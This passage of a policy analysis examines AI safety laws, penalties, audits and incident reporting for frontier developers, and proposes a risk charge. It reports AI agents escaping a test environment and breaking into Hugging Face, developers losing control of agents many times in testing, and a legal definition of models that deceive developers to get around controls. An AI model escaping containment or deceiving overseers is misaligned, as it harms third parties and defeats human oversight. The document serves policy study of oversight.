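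The dispute was about when the extra safeguards applied. Fortune reported that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said OpenAI seemed to be calling its own criteria ambiguous, but he thought they were clear. SB 53 punishes developers for breaking their own frameworks but lets them choose what to promise, which gives them a reason to write vaguely. An authority that prescribed the method for estimating risk would remove much of that freedom.

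The second accusation came in September. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a framework that OpenAI published in May, which committed it to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI then made three major releases, including GPT-6 Astra, without publishing any tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied and pointed to assessments under its older Preparedness Framework. According to the Midas Project, that framework doesn't assess loss of control.

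If the allegation is right and each release is one violation, the maximum fine is $3 million. If each missing tier counts as a violation, there are 12 violations and the maximum is $12 million. Both amounts are much smaller than the $250 million at stake in the two-week release delay.

The Midas Project could make both accusations by comparing public documents. Anyone can notice that a system card lacks a section the framework promised. But public documents don't show an outsider that a developer wrote "very low" when its private test results supported a higher rating. Detection under SB 53 may therefore be fairly likely for missing paperwork and very unlikely for understated risk.

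### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Such an incident should prompt an authority to check what the developer had declared, but the state laws may not have required OpenAI to report it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that all three laws define a reportable incident using the same four categories, three of which require actual harm, such as an injury or over $1 billion in damage.

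The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably met the first two parts of this definition, but that the third would have been the hardest to meet. They note that a report needs little more than the date and a brief summary, and recommend giving authorities investigative powers. For a risk charge, the definition should cover any loss of control that might change the supported estimate, even if nobody was hurt.

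California Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI in September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company on November 16. The suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and the complaint's title page does not mention SB 53 (California Attorney General's Office, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how securely it tested its models, missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

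According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give the state detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). No court has yet ruled on the dispute.

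The dispute over records matters for a risk charge because a developer that can withhold them can keep the probability of detection low. SB 53's penalty clause does not list refusing an investigator's request as a violation, whereas the EU can fine a company for refusing on the same scale as for breaking the substantive rules. An authority could also presume that the risk equals its reference figure until the developer hands over the records, so the developer would pay the full charge while it resisted.

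Older consumer laws may expose developers to larger penalties than the new AI laws do. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count one deceptive statement as many violations. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptively marketing pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. At the $2,500 maximum, penalties for 64,000 violations would cancel a $160 million gain. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation and the repayment of gains, according to PPC Land (2026).

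This route suits public claims better than confidential filings. A court could count violations by the number of customers who saw a misleading advertisement. No customer sees a risk figure that a developer sends privately to the authority, so a false filing might count as only one violation.

Private groups can also sue under the unfair competition law, though they cannot collect civil penalties. Four days before California sued, four advocacy groups asked for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The groups want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Such an order could cost a developer far more than a fine, but it would do little to encourage honest declarations if it applied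 equally to developers that had told the truth.

### The White House accord and the federal bills

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made voluntary commitments to the federal government in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

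The accord could raise the chance of detection if the auditors can see test results and incident records. But the companies will hire their own auditors, and the accord sets no fine for a false statement. An auditor's finding could still give a state attorney general the evidence for a lawsuit, if the auditor is free to share it.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, and the very largest to retain independent verifiers licensed by the government (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Licensing would give the government a way to punish lenient verifiers. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

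Senate negotiators have gone further with a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Fines of $1 million or $3 million would be even less adequate under such a law than they are now, because prior approval makes lying more profitable.

The newest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which three House members outlined on November 19. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), it would require frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a dangerous model. States could set stricter rules, so Illinois could keep its audits, and a state could add a risk charge with its own penalties. Under the Senate draft,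 a state's ability to do so would depend on which laws Congress chose to override.

The table leaves out these bills because their terms may still change. It covers the laws already passed and the White House accord.

| Regime | Declaration duty | Audit | Maximum penalty | True-up | Advance security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework, risk summaries for new models, confidential summaries of internal risks | None | $1 million per violation | None | None |
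| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Framework, model reports and incident reports | None | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | None | None |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Much the same as New York's, with frameworks from 2028 | Independent, every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | None | None |
| EU AI Act | Risk assessment, documentation and incident reports | At the Commission's discretion | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | None | None, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
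| White House accord | No risk figure required | Outside auditor hired by December 31, 2026 | None | None | None |
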